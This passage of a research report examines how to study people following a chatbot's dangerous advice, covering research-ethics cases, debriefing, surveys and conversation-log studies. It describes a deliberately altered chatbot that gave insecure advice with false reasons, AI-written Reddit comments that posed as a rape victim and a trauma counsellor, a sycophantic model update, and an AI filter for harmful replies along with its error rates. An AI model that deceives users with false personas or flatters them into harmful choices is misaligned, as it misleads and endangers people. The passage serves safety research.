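The most basic objection is that people can't consent to something they don't know about. A person who agrees to test how useful a chatbot is has not agreed to receive bad advice from it. Researchers sometimes reply that participants would have agreed anyway, and they can check this by describing the whole study to similar people and asking whether they would take part. But if 95% say yes, researchers running a study with 1,000 participants would still be deceiving about 50 people into something they would have refused. Authorised deception is a better reply, because it lets those who object to being misled stay away.

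Deception can also cause distress. The standard example is Milgram's experiment, which, according to the Gureckis Lab's *Research Ethics*, produced "severe psychological stress". Milgram replied with a survey in which 84% of his former participants said they were glad to have taken part and about 1% were sorry. The survey is less reassuring than it looks, because people who have done something disturbing have a motive to believe that it served a purpose. Gina Perry also found in Milgram's archives that many participants had gone home without learning that the shocks were fake.

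Ordinary deception seems to upset people much less. Stephen Smith and Deborah Richardson (1983) surveyed 464 psychology students who had taken part in experiments. The deceived students rated the experience more favourably than the others did, and good debriefing seemed to make up for the negative effects on students who felt harmed. The study compared students from different experiments, so it can't show that deception itself did no harm. In a study of wrong advice, the most likely distress is embarrassment, or worry about having followed similar advice at home.

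Another objection is that if researchers often lie, participants in later studies may stop believing them. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter tested this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008). They had some people play an economic game against a computer that the players thought was a person, and revealed the deception afterwards. They later invited everyone, deceived or not, to another experiment. The deception affected which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played. However, Max Krasnow and colleagues (2020) found that neither past experience of deception nor current suspicion changed the results of several well-known experiments. The damage may therefore be limited, but a study of dangerous advice is more vulnerable than most, because a suspicious person has an obvious reason to reject the advice.

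For example, suppose 40% of trusting participants would follow a wrong dose but only 10% of suspicious ones would. If a quarter of participants are suspicious, the study will find that 32.5% follow it. Leaving out the suspicious quarter wouldn't necessarily fix this, since they may also be the people who check doses most carefully at home. Participants can also doubt researchers who tell the truth. In the £97 donation experiment, only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human.

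Experimental economics journals generally refuse studies that lie to participants, because every researcher benefits when people believe the instructions and each lie weakens that trust. Many economists do accept withholding information, though. Under their rules, a researcher could probably tell participants truthfully that a chatbot makes mistakes, let a real model answer, and not point out which answers were wrong. Telling participants that a nurse wrote a chatbot's answer would be much harder to defend.

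### A secretly altered security chatbot

In their screen-lock experiment, Lit and colleagues falsely told participants that the purpose was to test a new chatbot. They planted bad advice in the last two tasks without disclosing the switch. The order of the tasks varied, so different people received bad advice about different subjects. The altered model recommended passwords of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, leaving a laptop unencrypted or opening two risky ports in the firewall. It also gave reasons, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords.

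After each task, the researchers asked whether the chatbot's instructions were clear, mainly to support the cover story that the study was a usability test. In a pilot with three people, they also avoided the word "trust" in case it revealed the real purpose. They asked about trust directly in the main experiment, and still nobody reported suspecting anything. An honest description, such as "we are studying how people use chatbots for computer security", might therefore have worked about as well as the false one.

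Participants changed the settings of a virtual Windows machine, so their own computers were not at risk. The researchers also told them not to type in a password they used elsewhere.

Some participants criticised the chatbot but followed its advice anyway. One complained that the chatbot gave no good justification for its password advice, then chose a password made from a friend's name and a pet's name. Another disliked AI in general and said people shouldn't rely on a chatbot to secure a computer, but still opened both firewall ports. People with no other source of advice may follow advice they distrust, because they still don't know which ports to leave closed.

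Correct directions also made bad advice more believable. The altered model knew where to find settings in Windows, and participants often gave it credit for that. One person's trust in the chatbot rose from two to three out of five on the task where it recommended turning off the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the setting were right. In the pilot, a participant who received bad directions and then bad password advice stopped trusting the chatbot altogether. Researchers who plant a wrong dose should therefore make sure the chatbot's other answers are competent. Otherwise participants may reject the dose because of a mistake that a real chatbot would rarely make.

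At the end, the researchers revealed that they had switched the chatbot and gave a presentation on the correct advice for all five subjects. Participants signed the real consent form only after this. Anyone who refused could have their data deleted and still receive the full $45. This gave people control over their data, though they had already taken part.

The presentation was essential, because someone who has learned that short passwords are fine may use one at home. But the debriefing had two weaknesses. Participants answered all the questionnaires before the reveal, so the study can't show whether their beliefs changed afterward. Both versions of the chatbot had also made mistakes that the researchers hadn't planned, and the researchers discovered the supposedly good version's mistakes only when they read the logs. That version advised one participant to raise the screen-lock delay from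 5 minutes to 30. The altered version wrongly told another that an antivirus company's browser would help keep the computer safe, and that participant installed it. A presentation on five subjects might correct the screen-lock advice but miss the browser advice. Researchers who use a live model should have someone read each conversation before that participant leaves.

### The covert Reddit experiment

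Participants in the security study at least knew they were in an experiment. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, learned in 2025 that they had been in one without knowing it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to The Decoder, the team posted 1,783 comments, and the most successful version, which tailored its arguments to the user, changed people's minds 18% of the time.

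The comments misled people about who was writing them as well as about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the researchers' instructions to the models falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

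The researchers defended the experiment by saying that disclosure would have made it unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They also said they had read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful. Both main claims have some merit. Readers might well have responded differently if they had known a comment came from an AI, and the experiment could show how people react to undisclosed AI in their normal surroundings, which is hard to do in a laboratory.

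But the secrecy was broader than the research question required. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without telling individual users which comments were fake. Ho (2025) reports that they told the moderators only after the experiment was over, and that the moderators would have declined. Expecting a refusal would be a poor reason not to ask. The moderators had worked with researchers before, and told Retraction Watch that they objected to the lack of notice and to researchers manipulating users instead of just observing them. OpenAI had earlier tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving its users.

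The university's ethics committee reviewed the project, warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging", and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, according to 404 Media. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also defended the project as insightful, called its risks minimal, and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish.

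Critics did not dispute that the subject was important or that experiments were needed. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called this experiment unethical but argued for better ones. Gilbert also thought the experiment had damaged the forum, because people may now wonder whether they are arguing with a bot.

The design also made a proper debriefing impossible. Moderators could publish an announcement, but the researchers had no list of who had read the comments, so some readers will never have seen the correction. That is bad enough when the comment is a false story from a supposed trauma counsellor, but a wrong dose posted on a health forum could kill someone before anyone knew they had read it.

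Users in the experiment marked comments that had changed their view, but nobody observed whether they then acted differently. The 18% is therefore a success rate for persuasion, and is weak evidence of how many people would follow dangerous advice.

### Telling people more in advance

Researchers can be more open before the study, at some cost to realism:

| What participants learn beforehand | Likely effect on following wrong advice |
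|---|---|
| Nothing about deception | Little, unless they become suspicious |
| Researchers will mislead them about some part of the study | Probably a small reduction |
| Some of the advice may be wrong | A small reduction if the warning is vague, a larger one if it is specific |
| Exactly which advice is wrong | A very large reduction if they only lacked that knowledge |

The evidence on authorised deception is encouraging but limited. Some of it comes from placebo research, which is relevant because placebos also work partly through a false belief. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz (2010) found that telling people in advance that a pain study involved deception didn't noticeably change the size of the placebo effect. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also knew there would be some deception, yet a model still persuaded many of them to give up a correct answer. Neither study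 shows that such a warning would have no effect when the advice is to take a dangerous dose, because participants then have more reason to wonder what the researchers are hiding. Authorised deception may also change who takes part, since people who dislike being misled can refuse, and they may be more sceptical of chatbots too.

A vague warning doesn't stop people from following wrong advice either, as the drone experiment showed. Many chatbots display a similar notice, so a study with a vague warning may be closer to daily life than one without. But if researchers announce that two of the next five answers are wrong, people will search for the errors and examine each answer far more closely than they would at home.

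That kind of search is still useful as a separate measurement. If 30% of people miss a harmful dose while they are looking for one, at least that many would probably miss it when they weren't looking. Missing the error is not the same as following the advice, but researchers can use the result to estimate how much users' own vigilance would protect them.

Researchers can be fully open with participants when people can recognise the advice as bad. For example, they can ask whether someone would drive after six beers because a chatbot said it was fine, since the participant already knows the danger. But advice to take too high a dose of a medicine is dangerous because people may not know the dose is wrong. If researchers tell them, the study measures only whether people would knowingly take too much.

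Researchers can measure how much the consent wording matters by randomly giving half of the participants a form that authorises deception and the other half one that warns of possible mistakes, then comparing what share of each group follows the same wrong answer. If the figures are 30% and 28%, the wording hardly matters and the more informative form is better. If they are 30% and 12%, any estimate for real life will depend on which form is closer to what users see.

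### Does debriefing correct beliefs?

Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a textbook definition that gives debriefing two aims: increasing participants' understanding and removing the possible harmful effects of deception. Like any intervention, a debriefing can fail, but researchers often treat these aims as achieved once participants have read a page of explanation.

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard's *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975) gives the classic evidence that false beliefs can survive debriefing. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and then received very high or low scores regardless of their answers. The researchers then explained that the scores were fake and randomly assigned. Even so, people who had received high scores went on rating their performance and ability more highly than people who had received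 low ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that false impressions tend to survive in this way, and why. This "process debriefing" generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves. Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler (2007) replicated the original finding and found that telling people the test itself was bogus also helped. Ross and colleagues' participants might reasonably have thought that the test was real and only the scores were false, so they could still think they were good at it.

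Such beliefs survive partly because people invent explanations for them. In a 1980 experiment by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read invented cases suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters. Many kept the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, especially if they had written down an explanation for it. Someone who has read that eight extra painkillers are safe may also have thought of a reason, such as "the packet limit is probably cautious". Telling them that the chatbot was wrong leaves that reason in place, so the debriefing should address it directly.

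Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of corrections, with 6,527 participants, and found that misinformation still had a small effect on average after it was corrected. Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy tested debriefing specifically in *Debriefing works* (2023). They showed participants invented news stories about COVID-19, debriefed them in detail and contacted them again a week later. They found no sign of lasting harm to the participants' beliefs, compared with people who hadn't seen the stories before.

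A week may be too short. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) found that the effects of most fact-checks they tested in four countries were still detectable more than two weeks later. But in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (2022), John Carey and colleagues found that corrections reduced false beliefs only temporarily. These corrections addressed false beliefs that people had encountered outside the study and could encounter again. An invented claim that nobody repeats should be easier to correct, while participants may see a popular myth about vitamins again as soon as they go online.

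To find out whether their own debriefing works, researchers need a control group that never saw the wrong advice. The belief that remains because of the study is

leftover belief = share of debriefed participants who believe the advice − share of the control group who believe it

Suppose 5% of 1,000 debriefed participants still think a harmful dose is safe, compared with 2% of 1,000 people in the control group. The study has then left about 30 people with a dangerous belief, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 46. An ethics board that approved the study because debriefing would remove the risk would want to know this. Without a control group, the researchers might attribute all 50 mistaken beliefs to the study, or none of them.

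Even if a debriefing corrects the dose, participants may conclude that they should never believe a chatbot, and later ignore correct advice to go to hospital. They may also feel foolish. Researchers can reduce both problems by telling participants which answers were right and explaining that the wrong one was designed to be convincing.

### People who leave early

In a laboratory, a researcher can debrief participants before they leave, but people in an online study can close the browser at any point, so even the best debriefing may miss some of them. Haotian Zhou and Ayelet Fishbach show in *The Pitfall of Experimenting on the Web* (2016) that many online participants do drop out, and that the dropout rate can differ between conditions, which can create false results.

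In a study of wrong advice, participants who leave early are a safety problem as well as a statistical one. If 1,000 people are advised to take a harmful dose and 8% leave before the debriefing, 80 people leave without being told the advice was wrong. Some may have left because the advice seemed absurd, but others may have believed it and thought they had what they needed. Researchers can't tell who believed it, so they have to treat all 80 as if they did.

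The simplest way to protect participants is to shorten the time between showing them the wrong answer and correcting it. Researchers can put the wrong answer last and correct it right after the participant's decision, before any long questionnaire. They should also keep a way to contact everyone who sees the wrong answer. Recruitment platforms often let researchers message participants without learning their names. A page that appears when someone closes the browser is less reliable because the browser may block it.

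If participants discuss an early correction online, they could spoil the study for later participants. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by telling each person immediately that the dose was wrong and what the right one is, but waiting until data collection ends to describe the hypothesis and the comparison between groups.

### A debriefing for a study of wrong health advice

Suppose participants ask a chatbot about Solvane, the made-up painkiller with a limit of four tablets a day, and the chatbot recommends eight more tablets to someone who has already taken four. Using an invented medicine greatly reduces the risk, because nobody can take Solvane at home. But participants may still come away thinking that packet limits don't matter, so they still need a debriefing. Every step below is more important if the study uses a real medicine.

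1. **Ask about suspicion.** On the same screen as the final decision, ask what participants think the study is about. After the reveal, many will say they knew all along.
2. **Correct the advice at once.** Begin with the right information: "The most anyone should take is four tablets a day. The chatbot's advice to take eight more was wrong and could have caused serious harm." Participants shouldn't be able to skip this screen.
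3. **Explain why it was wrong.** If the chatbot claimed that the packet limit was only for children, say that it applies to adults and explain why exceeding it is dangerous.
4. **Reveal the deception.** Say that the researchers planted the answer, which other answers were correct, and why participants couldn't know beforehand. If Solvane is invented, say so.
5. **Describe how false beliefs survive.** Tell participants that an idea can still feel true after they learn that it is false, particularly if they have thought of reasons for it.
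6. **Check what they now believe.** Ask for the daily limit and what they would do if they were still in pain after reaching it. Anyone who answers wrongly sees the correction again, and a member of the team contacts those who get it wrong twice.
7. **Deal with distress and real danger.** Explain that the answer was meant to be convincing, and offer a person to talk to. Ask whether anyone has recently taken more of a real medicine than the packet allows, and direct those who have to a pharmacist, a doctor or emergency help.
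8. **Offer to delete their data.** Pay people in full either way, and report how many withdrew from each group. If 40 of 100 participants followed the advice and 10 of those 40 withdrew out of embarrassment, the measured share would fall from 40% to 33%.
9. **Give them something to keep.** Send the correct information in writing, with a contact for questions. It shouldn't repeat the chatbot's argument, which someone might later mistake for advice.
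10. **Contact everyone who left early.** Send the correction the same day to anyone who saw the wrong answer but didn't finish step 6, and record how many opened it.
11. **Test the beliefs again.** After two weeks, ask participants and the control group the same questions about dose limits. If the debriefed group does worse, correct those participants again and change the procedure before recruiting anyone else.

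## Advice followed in daily life

In most of the experiments so far, people received advice while a researcher was responsible for them. To find out what people do with a chatbot's advice at home, researchers can ask them about it weeks later, read their conversations with the chatbot, or study cases in which someone got hurt. Each of these sources lacks something:

| Source | What the chatbot said | What the person did | How many people got similar advice |
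|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up studies | Known | Only what the person reports | Known |
| Records of conversations | Known | Unknown, unless the person mentions it in the chat | Known to the company |
| Reports of harm | Often unknown | Usually known | Unknown |

To measure how often people follow dangerous advice, researchers would need all three columns for the same people.

### A follow-up after two to three weeks

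Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 British adults through an online panel in July 2025. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight versions discussed the participant's problem and differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. The ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

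Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the model access to personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two instructions made no clear difference.

The 75.6% is not the chance that someone follows a particular piece of advice, because the researchers recorded one yes or no for the whole conversation. A 20-minute chat can contain many suggestions. If people decide about each suggestion separately and follow a share *f* of them, then after *k* suggestions

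share who follow at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If people had only a 13% chance of following each of ten suggestions, 75% would follow at least one. People might therefore follow a single dangerous suggestion much less often than the 75% figure implies.

The hobby group doesn't show what people would have done without advice either, because the model made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when the topic was hobbies. The trial therefore compares advice about problems with advice about hobbies. As with the person with the basket of mushrooms, someone who already planned to take up running and heard the chatbot recommend it could honestly report having followed the advice.

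Participants may also have said yes to please the researchers or because they misremembered. If 30% of people in both groups would have said yes regardless of what they did, the true shares among the rest would be about 65% and 42%, which are lower than the reported shares but further apart. Researchers could check some reports against other evidence, for example by asking participants who say they started walking more to share their phone's step count.

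### Severe problems and high stakes

In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, 62% of participants with the most severe problems said they had followed a chatbot's advice. They were the least likely to report following it, while people with moderately severe problems were the most likely. The researchers measured severity by combining participants' own ratings of their problems with GPT-4o's ratings based on the transcripts.

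The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the most important suggestion in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. They combined these grades into a stakes score and found no clear link between the score and whether people followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people reported following the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion implies. The estimate suggests slightly less following at higher stakes, and its uncertainty interval only just includes zero, so a modest decline is quite possible. Very few participants, apparently only seven, received advice at the top of the scale, and the researchers left that group out of their graph.

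The score also doesn't measure danger. Advice to marry or make a large investment would get a high score, even though either could be good advice. Swallowing a harmful dose would get the lowest possible grade for time because it takes only a few seconds.

The researchers also didn't vary the stakes at random. People who ask about a big decision may already be close to making it, which would raise the share who follow high-stakes advice. A safer study could have the chatbot randomly recommend one of two sensible actions for the same problem, such as reading a leaflet about back pain or booking an appointment with a physiotherapist. This would show whether people are less likely to follow more demanding advice, but not how they respond to danger.

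### How well intentions predicted following

Right after the conversation, participants rated how strongly they intended to follow the advice. These ratings were the best predictor of whether they later reported following it. In a statistical model that also included ratings of qualities such as how safe and how surprising the advice was, each extra point on the intention scale multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.9 (coefficient 0.66).

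Suppose a person with average ratings has a 75.6% chance of following the advice. Someone whose intention rating was one point higher would have a chance of about 86%, and someone whose rating was one point lower would have a chance of about 62%. Intention therefore helps identify who is more likely to follow advice, but many people with below-average intentions also follow it. Luettgau and colleagues don't report what share of the people who intended to follow the advice did so, which one would need to know to estimate from a survey of intentions how many people would follow it.

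The link may also be partly artificial, because the same people reported both the intention and the behaviour. Someone who remembers promising to call a friend may say that they called even if they did not.

### The filter that removed harmful answers

The trial was acceptable partly because a second AI model checked every reply before participants saw it. The researchers built this filter in several steps:

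1. Nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, helped to write rules for grading advice from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).
2. GPT-4 wrote about 6,700 examples of a question and an answer, covering every level of harm.
3. Two professionals graded each example, and a third stepped in if their grades differed by more than one level.
4. The researchers dropped graders who rarely agreed with others and examples that remained in dispute. They used most of the remaining 6,274 examples to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and kept some back for testing.
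5. During the trial, whenever the filter flagged a reply as harmful, the system discarded it and GPT-4o wrote another.

The filter correctly told harmless advice from harmful advice in 96% of the test examples. But the researchers had left out disputed examples and the middle level of harm, where mistakes are most likely. When they trained the model to pick the exact level from all five, it was right only 70% of the time. The professionals often disagreed with each other too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored 0.35 on medical advice and 0.11 on mental health. The 96% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and real conversations probably contain more doubtful ones.

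After the trial, the researchers read the replies that the filter had flagged and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages had been potentially harmful. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 participants (0.96%). This count leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed. If the filter caught only half of the harmful replies, the share of participants who would have received one without it would be closer to 2%, and some participants would have received harmful advice despite it. None reported any, but a person who is told a wrong dose may not recognise it as wrong.

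Because of the filter, the trial shows only how people respond to advice that passed a safety check. In each group, about 6–8% of participants developed notable symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, with no clear difference between those who discussed problems and those who discussed hobbies. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary advice from GPT-4o, but the trial didn't measure the effects of the answers that the filter removed. One conversation also doesn't show what happens when someone consults a chatbot every night for months.

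### Surveys of people who acted on health advice

Surveys cover advice that no researcher has filtered, and many people receive such advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. These figures measure only use, and someone can ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor and then ignore the answer.

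Other surveys ask what people did after getting health advice from AI. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey that asked more than 5,500 Americans whether AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. King's College London surveyed 2,093 British adults in March 2026, and King's Health Partners (2026) reports how many had decided against professional care because of a chatbot's response. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, asked 1,343 adults about their use of AI and whether they later saw a professional. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 online workers whether they had followed the advice they found, but only 63 of them had used chatbots for health. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions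 of most users* covers a survey by the company eHealth.

| Survey | Among people who used AI for health, the share who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | Skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the advice | 14% |
| King's Health Partners | Decided against professional care because of something a chatbot said | 21% |
| KFF | Did not later see a doctor about their physical health | About 42% |
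| Yun and Bickmore | Followed the advice | About 48% |
| Fierce Pharma | Acted on the advice without consulting a doctor | Almost two-thirds |

The results range from 14% to almost two-thirds largely because the surveys measured different things. The 42% in the KFF poll may include many people who never planned to see a doctor, so the chatbot didn't change their behaviour. Gallup and King's came closer to the definition of following because they asked whether the advice was the reason for what people did. But to answer, people have to judge what they would have done without the advice, and they may not know.

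Small samples add to the uncertainty. Yun and Bickmore's 48% comes from only 63 chatbot users, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 60%. Totals from large surveys can also be doubtful. Gallup projects its 14% to 14 million American adults, but it also reports that only 25% of adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of that group would be about 9 million people.

None of these surveys shows how much of the advice was dangerous, and none could include people who died from following it. Skipping a visit is harmless for someone with a cold but could be fatal for someone with a blood clot. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out people who didn't recognise unsafe advice, though they are the most likely to follow it, and includes people who mistook safe advice for unsafe advice.

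Skipping a visit is also unusually easy because it requires no action, so people may be much more likely to stay at home on a chatbot's advice than to buy and swallow something it recommends.

### Signs of action in real conversations

Conversation records show exactly what a chatbot advised, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and summarised them for the researchers.

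The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, where a person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. One model removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated how likely each remaining conversation was to disempower the user. If the risk was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered.

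| Sign in the conversation | Share of all conversations | Approximate number | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 | Sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted, then regretted it |
| The user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 | Came to believe in a conspiracy, and in some cases ended a relationship or confronted the supposed conspirators |

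These are direct signs that people act on what a chatbot tells them, and the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. But the percentages don't measure how often people follow dangerous advice, because about 40% of the conversations concerned software and most of the others probably contained no dangerous advice.

A more useful denominator is the number of conversations that carried a risk. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 13,200 conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's actions and 7,200 with a similar risk of distorting beliefs. If these were all such conversations in the sample, about 2% of the first group and 10% of the second contained signs that the harm had occurred. These shares are only a loose measure of how often people follow dangerous advice, because a person can adopt a false belief without acting on it, and some distorted actions,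 such as sending an embarrassing message to a former partner, aren't usually dangerous.

The researchers think their figures are probably lower bounds. They could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would detect an action only if the user came back to the same chat and mentioned it:

share detected = true share × share of those users who mention it in the same chat

If one in 20 people who acted against their values came back to say so, the true share would be 0.36% instead of 0.018%. Anyone who took a fatal dose would be missing from the count, because they could not come back to report it.

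False alarms, by contrast, would inflate the count. If the model wrongly flagged signs of action in 1% of the 13,200 riskier conversations, about 130 of the 270 cases would be false. The researchers compared the model's risk ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, so ratings one level apart can still differ on whether a conversation is risky.

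In the records, signs of actual harm were more common among users who were vulnerable, were emotionally attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. These are only associations, but they support the concern that trials that exclude people in crisis underestimate how often people follow dangerous advice.

Companies can't rely on users' ratings to find these cases. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those in which someone had adopted a false belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues think this suggests that people can adopt a false belief without realizing it.

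### The bromide case and other reports of harm

Reports of harm start from an injury and work backwards to the advice. The best-documented example is the man with bromide poisoning from the beginning of this report. According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he was 60 and had no history of mental illness when he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he began hallucinating and tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper limit, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

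A man who had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months, which made him seriously ill. He had studied nutrition at college, but that didn't protect him. The case shows that a person can act on a chatbot's answer in real life, even when doing so takes considerable effort.

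It is less clear that he followed advice in the strict sense. Without a record of the conversation, his doctors could not know what ChatGPT had told him. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, but they thought this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. He may have turned a correct statement about chemistry into a plan for his diet. Developers would still want to prevent such cases, but a study that counted only explicit recommendations would miss them.

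The case can't show how often this happens. The report would be the same whether ten people or a million had received a similar answer, if only one had eaten bromide. Researchers also can't estimate the rate by counting published cases, because doctors publish the unusual ones. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to be worth an article, but a patient who damages their liver with too many ordinary painkillers may never be asked about chatbots. Even in this case, the man didn't mention the bromide until his condition had improved.

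Lawsuits are another source of reports. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a Florida man who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after reducing her medication, alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. These claims are unproven, but lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence than medical reports because courts can order companies to hand over conversations. They will still be a poor guide to how often people follow dangerous advice, since people sue mainly when the harm is severe.

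Reports of harm also lag behind the technology. The doctors thought the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* in October 2026, none made the same mistake. So the case is weak evidence about how often current chatbots give such answers, though people may be just as willing to act on them.

Poison centres could ask every caller whether a chatbot had influenced what they took. This would show what share of poisonings involve chatbots, and a rise in that share would be an early warning. Researchers would still need to know how many people received a dangerous answer to work out what share followed it, and only chatbot companies have those records.

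### Model updates as natural experiments

None of these sources shows what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently. Researchers can't ethically give people a worse chatbot to find out, but companies sometimes release one by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Such an update is a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't cause but can study by comparing people before and after it.

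The GPT-4o update is especially useful because OpenAI reversed it. Suppose researchers counted the conversations in which users said they had stopped taking a prescribed medicine after the chatbot approved. If the count rose with the update and fell when it was reversed, a gradual change in who uses ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation. Most users also didn't choose the update, so those who received it were not unusually trusting.

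If signs of action normally appear in 0.018% of conversations, as in the Claude data, the comparison would require about 130,000 conversations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 9 million to have the same chance of detecting a 10% increase. A large company has that many, but outside researchers would need its help.

A flattering model may endorse more bad ideas, and it may also make people more willing to follow the ones it endorses. Counting actions before and after the update measures both effects together. To separate them, researchers would have to compare people who received equally bad advice from each version. The update was also available for only a few days, while some people may take weeks to act. Finally, users who hear that a chatbot has become absurdly flattering may invent stories to test it.

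The effects of ordinary model releases are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it took several months and a change in the models' behaviour should have had a more immediate effect. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

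A gradual release would make the comparison much more reliable. If a company gives an update to a random tenth of its users first, the other nine-tenths show what would have happened without it:

effect of the update = change among users who have it − change among users who don't

News stories, holidays and seasonal illnesses affect both groups, so they cancel out. The company would have to choose the first users at random, because people who volunteer for new features may already be more likely to follow a chatbot's advice.

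## Estimating real-life following from safe studies

A company that runs a health chatbot may want to know how many users will take a harmful dose on its advice. No safe study measures that number directly, so researchers have to combine results from several study designs, and each step requires an assumption that could be wrong.

### From dangerous advice to harm

Five things have to happen before a chatbot's wrong dose harms someone:

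| What has to happen | Studies that can measure how often | What researchers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives dangerous advice | Expert grading of answers, records of conversations | The graded questions resemble the ones users ask |
| The person doesn't see the danger | Proxy tasks, tests in which people search for errors | Participants are about as alert as users at home |
| The person decides to act | Vignettes, simulated danger, trials with a stopping point | People would make the same decision if the consequences were real |
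| The person is able to act | Follow-up studies, surveys of what people keep at home | The dangerous act is about as easy as the acts in the study |
| Nothing stops the person | Follow-up studies, reports of harm | Near misses come to light as well as injuries |

If the five shares are *g*, *u*, *d*, *a* and *n*, in the order of the table, then

share of conversations that end in the harmful act = *g* × *u* × *d* × *a* × *n*

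Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot recommends a harmful dose in 1% of conversations about painkillers. Of the people who receive this advice, 70% don't see the danger, and 40% of those decide to take the dose. Of the people who decide to take it, 80% have enough tablets, and nothing stops 90% of those who do. Someone then takes a harmful dose in about 20% of the conversations in which the chatbot recommended one, or about 0.2% of all conversations about painkillers. If 5% of the people who saw the danger also decided to take the dose, the 20% would rise to about 21%.

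Each share applies only to people who have got through the earlier steps, so a survey of the general population can give the wrong figure. Perhaps only half of households have a particular painkiller, but almost everyone who asks a chatbot how much of it to take will have some. Errors also multiply, so if researchers overestimated each of the five shares by 20%, their final figure would be about 2.5 times the true one.

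Studies that measure several steps at once reduce this problem. In the screen-lock experiment, participants had to judge the bad advice, decide what to do and find the right setting, so a single count measured three of the five steps together.

### How often chatbots give dangerous advice

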